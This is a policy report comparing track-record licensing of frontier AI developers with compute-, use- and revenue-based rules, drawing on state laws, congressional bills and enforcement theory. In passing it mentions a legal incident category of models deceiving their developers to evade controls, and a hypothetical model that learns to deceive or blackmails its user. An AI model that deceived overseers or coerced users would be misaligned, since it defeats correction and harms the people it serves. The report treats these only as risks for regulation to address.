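# Licensing AI developers by demonstrated track record rather than by technology category

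## What would it mean to license an AI developer by its track record?

A track-record licence would give an AI developer more or less freedom to release new models depending on how safe its earlier ones had proved. A company with no record, or a bad one, would need a regulator's approval before each release, while a company with a long, clean record could release first and be audited afterwards. The idea mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

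The main AI laws in Europe and the United States sort AI systems by their purpose or by the computing power used to train them, and they sort companies by revenue rather than by track record.

### What a licence is

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. For example, nobody may drive on a public road without a licence, drivers must keep to the licence's conditions, and the authority can revoke it.

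In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, described three stages of AI development, any of which a government could license: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. If it licensed all three, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could also require only the deployment licence and refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly. Smith proposed requiring security against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities during and after training, and monitoring once people are using the model. These conditions all concern the model being licensed, so a company that had released ten models without incident would not get a licence more easily than a company with no such record.

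A standard also binds everyone in a trade, but a firm that believes it complies can go ahead without asking anyone. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed and sues. Smith argues for licensing largely out of concern that this would be too late for the worst AI harms. A voluntary certificate is an outside body's statement that a firm meets some norm. The firm can sell its product without one, though customers and insurers may hold that against the firm.

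American policy has mixed these instruments and mostly stopped short of a licence. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the political mood has since turned against the idea. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section creating it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

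A Senate draft from September 2026 would go further, pairing a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A blocking power resembles a licence, except that developers may release a model unless the government blocks it.

Illinois has a registration requirement that looks even more like a licence. From January 1, 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and a company meets the requirement by filling in the form and paying the fee. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, on top of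 any fees owed. Over a year, that penalty comes to less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

### How the law sorts AI now

Most current AI law is category-based regulation: the type, use or technical size of a system triggers the rules, whoever makes it.

The European Union's AI Act first classifies AI systems by use. It bans some practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, subject to extra duties. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

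Sorting by use works badly for a model that can do almost anything, so the Act has a separate class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two ways a model can fall into this class. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). Or the European Commission can decide that the model is equivalent, using criteria that include its size, benchmark scores and number of users but not the developer's past conduct.

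The American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The statute, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These thresholds may change. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the state must review the definitions every year, and the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

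New York and Illinois have largely copied California. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version identified large developers by computing power, but the final one uses California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. It was the third state to legislate and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and to have it audited begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

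Federal proposals use similar criteria with different thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, would cover a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a federal office would license the "independent verification organizations" that audit large developers twice a year, but the developers themselves would need no licence. The June executive order classifies models by capability alone. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of how well they perform cyber operations.

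Computing power appeals to legislators as a test because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. But it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that such nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose. As training methods improve, a very capable model can be trained with less computing power than the threshold.

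The revenue test looks at the company, but only if it has trained a big enough model. This moves the test partway towards entity-based regulation, in which features of a company, such as its spending on AI research, trigger rules aimed at its conduct. Revenue is weak evidence of safety, though. California's legislature chose it to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

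### Performance, management and track record

"Performance" already has a settled meaning in regulation, and it differs from the one a track-record licence needs. Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) contrasts this with a design standard, which prescribes how to comply. One of its examples is the vegetation beside a railway line. A tight performance standard requires plants to stay at least three feet from the track, while a loose one requires that they not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". Under either standard the railway can mow, spray or keep goats, whereas a design standard would specify which method to use.

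An AI equivalent might require a model to refuse a very high share of requests for help with a biological weapon in an agreed test, and leave the developer to work out how. This helps only if the regulator can measure the result that matters, which is often hard.

When nobody can yet specify the right result, legislators tend to fall back on management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how they decide that a capability has become dangerous, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. The law does not prescribe the answers. John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes too fast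 for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Suppose two developers bring a regulator models with identical test scores and equally good risk plans, but one of them released a model last year that hurt people. Under a management rule, or a performance standard that tests whether the product meets a target, both developers would get the same answer. Under a track-record licence they might not, because the regulator would consider whether a firm's past results should change what it may do next.

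Coglianese and Nash list four regulatory uses of performance: as the content of the rules, as a guide to where enforcement effort should go, as a trigger for putting firms under different tiers of rules, and as a measure of the agencies themselves. Most of the literature, including their own article, is about the first use. A track-record licence belongs to the third. It is closely related to state-dependent enforcement, in which a regulator groups firms by their past conduct and inspects and punishes them accordingly. State-dependent enforcement changes how often the regulator inspects a firm and how severely it punishes violations, but it doesn't change the firm's rights.

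State AI law already takes a developer's record into account to a limited extent, by raising the maximum fine for repeat violations. Illinois caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and New York's amended act sets the same caps. A prior violation therefore triples the maximum fine for the next one, but it cannot delay the developer's next release.

### Four choices in any scheme

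Anyone who designs a track-record licence has to decide whether to judge the whole firm, a product line or a single model. A firm-wide record is the longest, but a company that has run chatbots safely for years may have little experience with agents that act on their own. A single model's record is the most relevant, but it is empty on release day. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates under common control, and a firm-wide licence would have to combine their incidents in the same way. Otherwise, a company could keep incidents off its record by launching its riskier models through a subsidiary.

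Then there is the matter of what to count. SB 53 offers a ready-made unit, the "critical safety incident", and Illinois has copied it. It covers four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk coming true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
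- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four require that someone has already been harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer's count would stay at zero. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the federal draft differs in not requiring actual harm and in leaving out deception by the model. The same year of operation could therefore produce a clean record under one definition and a poor one under the other.

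A regulator can also count precursor events, such as a safeguard failing without consequence. These are less serious failures that are fairly common and can lead to a rare disaster. Any count has to be divided by exposure, the amount of use over which a record is measured, such as miles for cars, patients for surgeons or engine-hours for aircraft. For AI, exposure might be measured in conversations or hours of work by agents, but no unit is obviously right.

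The designer must also decide what a developer gets for a good record. It might be release without prior approval, a shorter notice period, permission to reach more users, or fewer inspections. Most discussion is about release, but some of the danger arises during training, a gap Smith pointed out for licensing in general. A rival state could steal a half-finished model from a badly secured data centre. A developer with broad release rights and poor security would look safe until that happened.

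The last element is demotion, which moves a firm to a lower tier and takes away rights it had earned. The trigger could be an incident, a late report, a false statement or a breach of the firm's own safety framework. Demotion could be automatic, or the regulator could have discretion and hold a hearing first. An automatic rule is harder to lobby against, but it treats careless and unlucky firms alike.

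### An invented licence

The following scheme is invented and uses round numbers. No legislature has proposed it. It is a simple case of graduated deployment rights, a series of tiers that runs from closely supervised release to release without prior approval. Each tier has its own rights, duties and level of inspection.

| Tier | What the developer needs to release a model | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
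| 1 | The regulator's approval, for every model | Review before release |
| 2 | 30 days' notice to the regulator | Audit |
| 3 | Its own safety case | Audit after release |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer moves up one tier after 12 months and two releases without a serious incident, and moves down one tier after a serious incident.

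A hypothetical company enters tier 1 in January 2027. It wins approval for two models that year, neither causes a serious incident, and it moves to tier 2 in January 2028. It then gives notice of two more models, also without a serious incident, and reaches tier 3 in January 2029. Moving from tier 1 to tier 3 takes at least two years and four releases. In March 2029, one of the company's models causes a serious incident. The company drops to tier 2 and cannot return to tier 3 until at least March 2030, and only if it has released two more models without a serious incident.

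This licence answers the four questions crudely. The record belongs to the whole firm. The scheme counts serious incidents but doesn't define them, and could use either California's wording or the federal draft's. It measures exposure in months and releases, so a company whose two models served a thousand people earns as much credit as one whose models served a billion. A clean record earns speed and freedom from prior review, which a developer loses only after a serious incident. A developer in tier 1 has no lower tier to fall to, so an incident only restarts its 12 months.

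American frontier developers already have roughly the rights that the invented licence would make them earn. In California, a large frontier developer can release a new model without anyone's approval, but it must publish a report by the day of release that includes a summary of its own risk assessments. Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028. These arrangements are close to tier 3, though a proper safety case would require more than those summaries. If a legislature adopted the scheme and started every developer in tier 1, careful and careless firms would both lose those rights on the first day, unless the regulator gave credit for releases from before the licence existed.

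## Why judge the developer rather than the technology, and who proposes it?

The fullest case for regulating AI companies instead of their models is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published it in July 2025, and Ball wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose identifying the few firms at the frontier in law, for example by how much they spend, and then supervising what those firms do. They do not propose giving more freedom to firms with a safe record. Their argument therefore supports judging the developer rather than the technology, but basing a licence on the developer's track record needs a separate argument.

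### What a model threshold misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because computing gets cheaper every year, that threshold would eventually have covered ordinary models, so a later amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.

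The longer o1 runs on a question, the better it tends to do, so some of its ability comes from computing power spent after training, which the bill didn't count. Other frontier developers soon adopted the same approach. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Training compute is also hard to define. If a developer trains a model on text that another model generated, does the compute used to generate that text count? Does a failed run count twice when engineers restart it from a checkpoint? If a model keeps learning after release, is all of its later use "training"? Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer each of these questions. But two states might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

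A legislature could instead drop the proxy and regulate any model that shows a dangerous trait, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing for such traits. The public relies on developers to find them, and a developer that never ran the test would never trigger the rules. The same worry applies to a track-record licence if the record consists of problems the developer itself finds and reports.

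Some dangers lie in a company as a whole rather than in any one model. A rival state might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a very capable autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of certain unpublished biological data, and the other is a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the danger comes from one company holding both.

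### What rules about use miss

Their example of a use-based rule is Texas's HB 1709, which state legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that affect people's access to things like jobs, loans and housing.

The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company posting a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

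A legislature could fix the bad definition in HB 1709 by narrowing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to resolve through better drafting. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the businesses that later use it can neither detect nor repair the problem. A rule addressed to the user also makes little sense when the model blackmails that user.

### What would trigger an entity-based rule, and what it would cover

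Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could count only spending on computing. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so they expect such attempts to be obvious.

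They take no position on how heavy the duties should be. The options range from requiring companies to disclose their riskiest activities to having government inspectors oversee AI laboratories as closely as they oversee nuclear power plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before an especially risky decision.

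The most useful part of the design is its reporting schedule. Under a model-based rule, a duty applies when a company releases a "new model", so somebody has to decide whether an update counts as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any model it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whatever it called them. The invented licence has the same problem as a model-based rule because it counts releases. A developer could release two trivial updates in a year and claim its promotion.

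They compare AI companies to banks and contrast them with drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a maker does after shipping a drug rarely makes it more dangerous, though the US Food and Drug Administration has also tried certifying firms, for medical software. A bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's controls fail. They argue that frontier AI looks more like banking because developers must constantly defend a widely used model against people trying to get around its safeguards. A compromised model could also damage the other models and systems that its developer uses it to build or monitor.

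### From the size of a firm to its conduct

The sample trigger covers a company that spends $1.1 billion but not one that spends $900 million. The paper includes no way for a careful company above the threshold to earn lighter duties than a reckless one.

A track-record licence also assumes that a regulator can learn something about a company's next model from how its past ones turned out. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself. This gives the assumption some support, because if those processes carry over from one model to the next, past results are evidence about them.

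But the comparison with banks counts against relying on a developer's track record. If one lapse can make a safe product dangerous overnight, last year's clean record is a weak reason to look less closely this year. The entity-based argument is a good reason to examine the whole firm, but a much weaker reason to exempt a firm with a good history.

### The case for categories

The harm a system can do depends on its capabilities, and a developer's record comes from earlier models that may have been less capable. A developer whose models have never been able to help anyone make a virus will have a perfect record on viruses. If its next model can help, that record is no evidence that its safeguards work.

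This problem is especially serious if developers can't predict what a new model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several research institutes, argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. It suggests that stricter standards in the future could include avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models. That would also make track records more informative, because each model would resemble the one before it.

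A single company also makes products with very different risks. A firm-wide tier would give a spelling assistant the same route to market as an agent that searches for weaknesses in computer networks.

A billion-dollar threshold would also miss dangerous projects by small developers. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who used a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Neither paper's proposal covers such narrow systems, for which Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted rules would be better.

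General-purpose models behind the frontier are harder for entity-based regulation to handle. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, many developers below the spending threshold could cause serious harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. Their best reply is that the most advanced firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, whatever governments did about other developers. That is a persuasive reason to supervise those firms, but it doesn't settle what they should be allowed to release.

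Defenders of categories can respond to the story of o1 by proposing to keep updating the threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes this approach. It would have a regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued that regular updates can't fix a proxy that keeps getting worse, and that dangerous capabilities were still too poorly understood to serve as a trigger.

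The second half of that answer is less convincing now than the first. The June 2026 executive order includes classified cyber tests, so the American government evidently thinks it can measure at least one dangerous capability.

For some risks, the developer's identity may hardly matter. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be catastrophic in anyone's hands would see no value in a licence that a company could earn through good behaviour.

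Drafters often mix the two approaches. ARI's blueprint covers a developer only if it has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call a model-based trigger with firm-wide duties a possible "sensible, intermediate step". A track-record licence could also mix them if regulators used capability to limit how much freedom any developer can have, and a developer's record to decide how much of that freedom it gets.

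### The early licensing proposals

None of the main American proposals since 2023, as their authors or close readers describe them, would give a developer wider rights to release models because its earlier ones proved safe, though under several of them a developer with a bad record could lose rights.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and "could take that license away". Anderljung and colleagues set out a similar idea in more detail the same year. Under their proposal, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. To get and keep the deployment licence, it would have to show that it complied with safety standards.

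Their proposal has something like graduated deployment rights, since a model might be released without restriction, with safeguards, or not at all. That decision depends on the model's assessed risk, regardless of the developer's history. History matters only when it is very bad. In their hypothetical example, the authorities could shut a company out of the market if it repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. They note in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity, but they don't choose between them.

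The best-known objection to licensing is Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, the licences kept competitors out and enriched their holders, who then used their political power to weaken the conditions attached. Broadcasters, for example, originally had to serve goals such as fairness and a diversity of voices, but over the years the industry got those expectations reduced or removed.

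Wheeler also thought licensing only the biggest models was impractical, because anyone could download a smaller one and modify it. The FCC has a similar problem with pirate radio. One station it shut down consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

Wheeler's objection about pirates is weaker against a licence for frontier developers than it looks. Adapting a free model is cheap, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so one would be hard to build at home. The objection does apply to models that are behind the frontier but still dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer for those either.

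Wheeler's complaint about licensees' political power is more worrying for a track-record licence. Powerful companies would lobby to weaken the rules on demotion, and newcomers would start with no record. He instead proposes a dedicated agency that would set standards for the effects of all AI products, much as the FCC limits the radio signals that a talking toy may emit, whoever makes it.

### Private oversight

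Ball's own proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies on a different reward. The government would authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be optional, and developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models.

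Of these proposals, this one comes closest to rewarding a developer for good conduct. But the reward is legal protection, and a developer could release the same models without a certificate. To get the certificate, a developer has to demonstrate a standard of care, which it could meet without a long history of safe releases.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, starts from the problem that governments don't know what the companies are building. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them. They would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested each model and what risks they know of. That is far more than the names and addresses that Illinois will collect. Developers wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register.

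Commercial customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would quickly stop a model's deployment. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". The government could suspend a registration for reasons unrelated to the developer's own conduct. For example, if one company discovered a dangerous capability in its model, the government might suspend other companies' models until those companies had tested for it.

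Past conduct matters directly in Hadfield's separate scheme for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by, say, signing contracts or running a website. If an agent broke the rules governing its conduct, the government could revoke its registration and with it the agent's permission to operate. That decision would depend on the agent's own record rather than its developer's.

Hadfield also wants "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of false statements by chatbots or an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers. It would then license private regulators to work out what companies must do to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator whose methods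 failed to deliver the outcomes, and having several regulators would make it practical to remove one.

This is a form of performance-based licensing, except that it applies to the inspector. Hadfield argues that a government can judge results even if it doesn't know how to produce them. That seems right for chatbot errors and car accidents, which happen often enough to count. It is less clear for Hadfield's example of bioweapons, where the government would have to judge whether a model adds to the existing risk. Somebody would have to estimate that from tests, since waiting to see what happened would be unacceptable.

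### What the companies and their critics want

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for something much weaker than a licence. The blueprint it published on June 2, as described in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under this test, a developer with a terrible record would therefore be as free to release a model as one with a perfect record. The blueprint would also keep developers liable for severe harms, but Khan notes that it states this only as a principle.

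Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. According to Khan, it proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government power to block or reverse deployments that fail. Nothing in Khan's description suggests that passing one test would make a developer's next test easier.

The framework may also be a poor guide to what Anthropic will lobby for. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

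ARI's blueprint gives more weight to a developer's conduct, but only as grounds for tighter oversight. Government examiners would check each covered developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. A safety incident or a whistleblower's report could prompt an extra examination, and examiners' findings from a company's filings about automated AI research could lead to stricter reporting duties. In an emergency, senior officials could also halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours, unless the government asked a court for longer.

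ARI has no lighter tier for developers that perform well. Private inspectors might eventually take over part of the work, but only once there were enough competent ones, and a developer's behaviour would not affect that decision. Good performance could even make the rules stricter, because if one developer shows that a stronger safety measure is feasible, the regulator may require more of all developers in the next cycle.

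The blueprint handles self-reporting better than a simple track-record licence would. Under ARI's rules, no developer would be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. A licence that automatically demoted a company after each reported incident would break that rule. It could keep the rule by demoting companies for the incident itself, however the regulator learned of it, but a company that reported its own incident might still see the demotion as punishment for reporting.

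Some campaigners argue that the companies' conduct is a reason not to give any of them more latitude. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and wrote that the leading companies "have now broken the public trust time and again". The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits for all advanced AI, with no exception for companies that had behaved better.

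### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. This resembles tier 1 of the invented licence, applied to everyone. In their description, the approval is for the model, and they mention no way for a developer to earn an exemption.

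Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte, required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, where Ball has been a fellow, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Freedman wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", which is close to Hadfield's idea of judging the inspectors by results.

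Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could make developers set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of this would start after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halts would start almost at once.

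SAFE AI would come closest to giving a regulator the information it needs to license companies by track record, because its evaluators would see how a company behaved between releases. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, though, the evaluators would use that access to judge models, and a company that had passed ten evaluations would face the eleventh on the same terms as the first.

A narrower bill from July, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would also be based on a present danger rather than the company's history.

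Federal officials already seem to be deciding which models developers can release, although the June executive order is formally voluntary. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Officials who decide case by case may well trust some companies more than others, so a developer's record could already affect how soon it can release a model. If so, nobody has told developers what counts towards that record or how to improve it.

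## Do firms behave better when their past conduct decides how they are treated?

A track-record licence assumes that a firm will take more care now if carelessness would lead to worse treatment later. Regulators of factories, mines and nursing homes have used this incentive for decades, though mostly by varying penalties and inspections rather than what firms are allowed to do. Economists have tried to estimate how much it changes firms' behaviour.

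### Starting gently and escalating

The best-known theory of the practice comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which recommends tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates until a firm cheats, punishes it when it does, and forgives it once it complies again. Many scholars at the time thought that companies obey the law only under threat of punishment, while most regulators thought persuasion worked better. Ayres and Braithwaite took the idea of tit-for-tat from John Scholz, who had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to exploit the other although both do better if both cooperate.

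They draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base because the regulator uses it most. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it.

The middle steps matter a lot in designing a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some agencies are weak because their only effective power is to suspend or withdraw the licence. Putting a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator could only do it for an extraordinary offence, and the station knows this. A firm that expects to negotiate also has a reason to delay even cheap repairs, since the regulator may settle for less. Escalation removes that reason by increasing penalties and inspections while the firm waits.

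Much of the evidence comes from Braithwaite's interviews with executives and observation of inspections, in industries that included coal mining, drug manufacturing and nursing homes. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive changes even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Safety directors at mines would take an inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned much less. This is decent evidence that inspectors lose information when they punish first, but it doesn't show whether agencies that escalate have fewer accidents. People may also behave unusually well while an inspector and a researcher are watching.

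Ayres and Braithwaite describe another pyramid that is closer to a licence, because it changes the rules rather than the penalties. It runs from self-regulation at the base to detailed government rules with automatic punishment at the top. They apply it to a whole industry, so a careful firm could face stricter rules because its competitors were careless. A track-record licence would apply the same idea to each firm separately.

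### Harrington's two groups

Economists reached a similar policy by assuming that a firm complies only when doing so is profitable. That assumption makes it hard to explain why so many firms comply when inspections are rare and fines are small. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) explains and tests an answer that Winston Harrington proposed in 1988. In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a "good" group that it seldom inspects and a "bad" group that it inspects often. It moves firms between the groups based on what inspectors find.

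Suppose complying costs a firm 100 per period and the fine is 150. The regulator inspects a firm with probability 0.2 in the good group and 0.5 in the bad group. A firm caught breaking the rules in the good group pays nothing but moves to the bad group. In the bad group, a firm pays the fine if caught and returns to the good group if it passes an inspection. The firm treats a cost next period as 0.9 of the same cost today.

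The fine alone would not deter anyone, because even in the bad group, breaking the rules costs 0.5 × 150 = 75 on average, while complying costs 100.

Now take a firm that breaks the rules in the good group and complies in the bad one. Let G be its expected cost, now and in the future, when it is in the good group, and B the same when it is in the bad group:

G = 0.9 × (0.2B + 0.8G)

B = 100 + 0.9 × (0.5G + 0.5B)

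The first equation has no cost for the current period, because the firm neither complies nor pays a fine, but the firm has a 0.2 chance of being in the bad group next period. The second includes the cost of complying and a 0.5 chance of leaving the bad group. Solving them gives G = 247 and B = 384, so this strategy costs the firm less than always breaking the rules or always complying.

| Strategy | Expected cost from the good group | Expected cost from the bad group |
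| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply only in the bad group | 247 | 384 |
| Always break the rules | 482 | 750 |
| Always comply | 1,000 | 1,000 |

(Complying only in the good group is never the cheapest strategy.)

In the bad group, complying costs the firm 25 more this period than cheating would. But complying also gives it a 0.5 chance of moving out of that group, which would save it 137 from next period on. That chance is worth about 62 today, so the firm complies. Economists call this extra incentive leverage. With these numbers, it would make firms in the bad group comply at any cost up to about 195, even though the expected fine is 75.

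On average, a firm spends five periods violating the rules in the good group before an inspector catches it, then two periods complying in the bad group before it passes an inspection. It therefore complies about 29% of the time and never pays a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly across all firms, the expected fine would be about 43 and no firm would comply.

This result is awkward because every firm in the good group is breaking the rules and every firm in the bad group is following them. A regulator that took membership of the good group as proof of safety, and gave those firms more freedom, would be giving it to the firms that break the rules.

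This happens partly because a firm that complies while in the bad group suffers nothing except more inspections. Suppose each period in the bad group also cost the firm money however well it behaved, such as through sales lost while waiting for a regulator's approval. With the other numbers unchanged, firms in the good group would start complying once that cost passed about 306 per period, roughly three times the cost of compliance.

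A track-record licence might therefore work better than Harrington's scheme, since demotion would take away rights that are worth money. It might also work where fines are small, as under the Illinois and New York laws, because delaying a major release by a few months could cost a large developer far more than the maximum fine.

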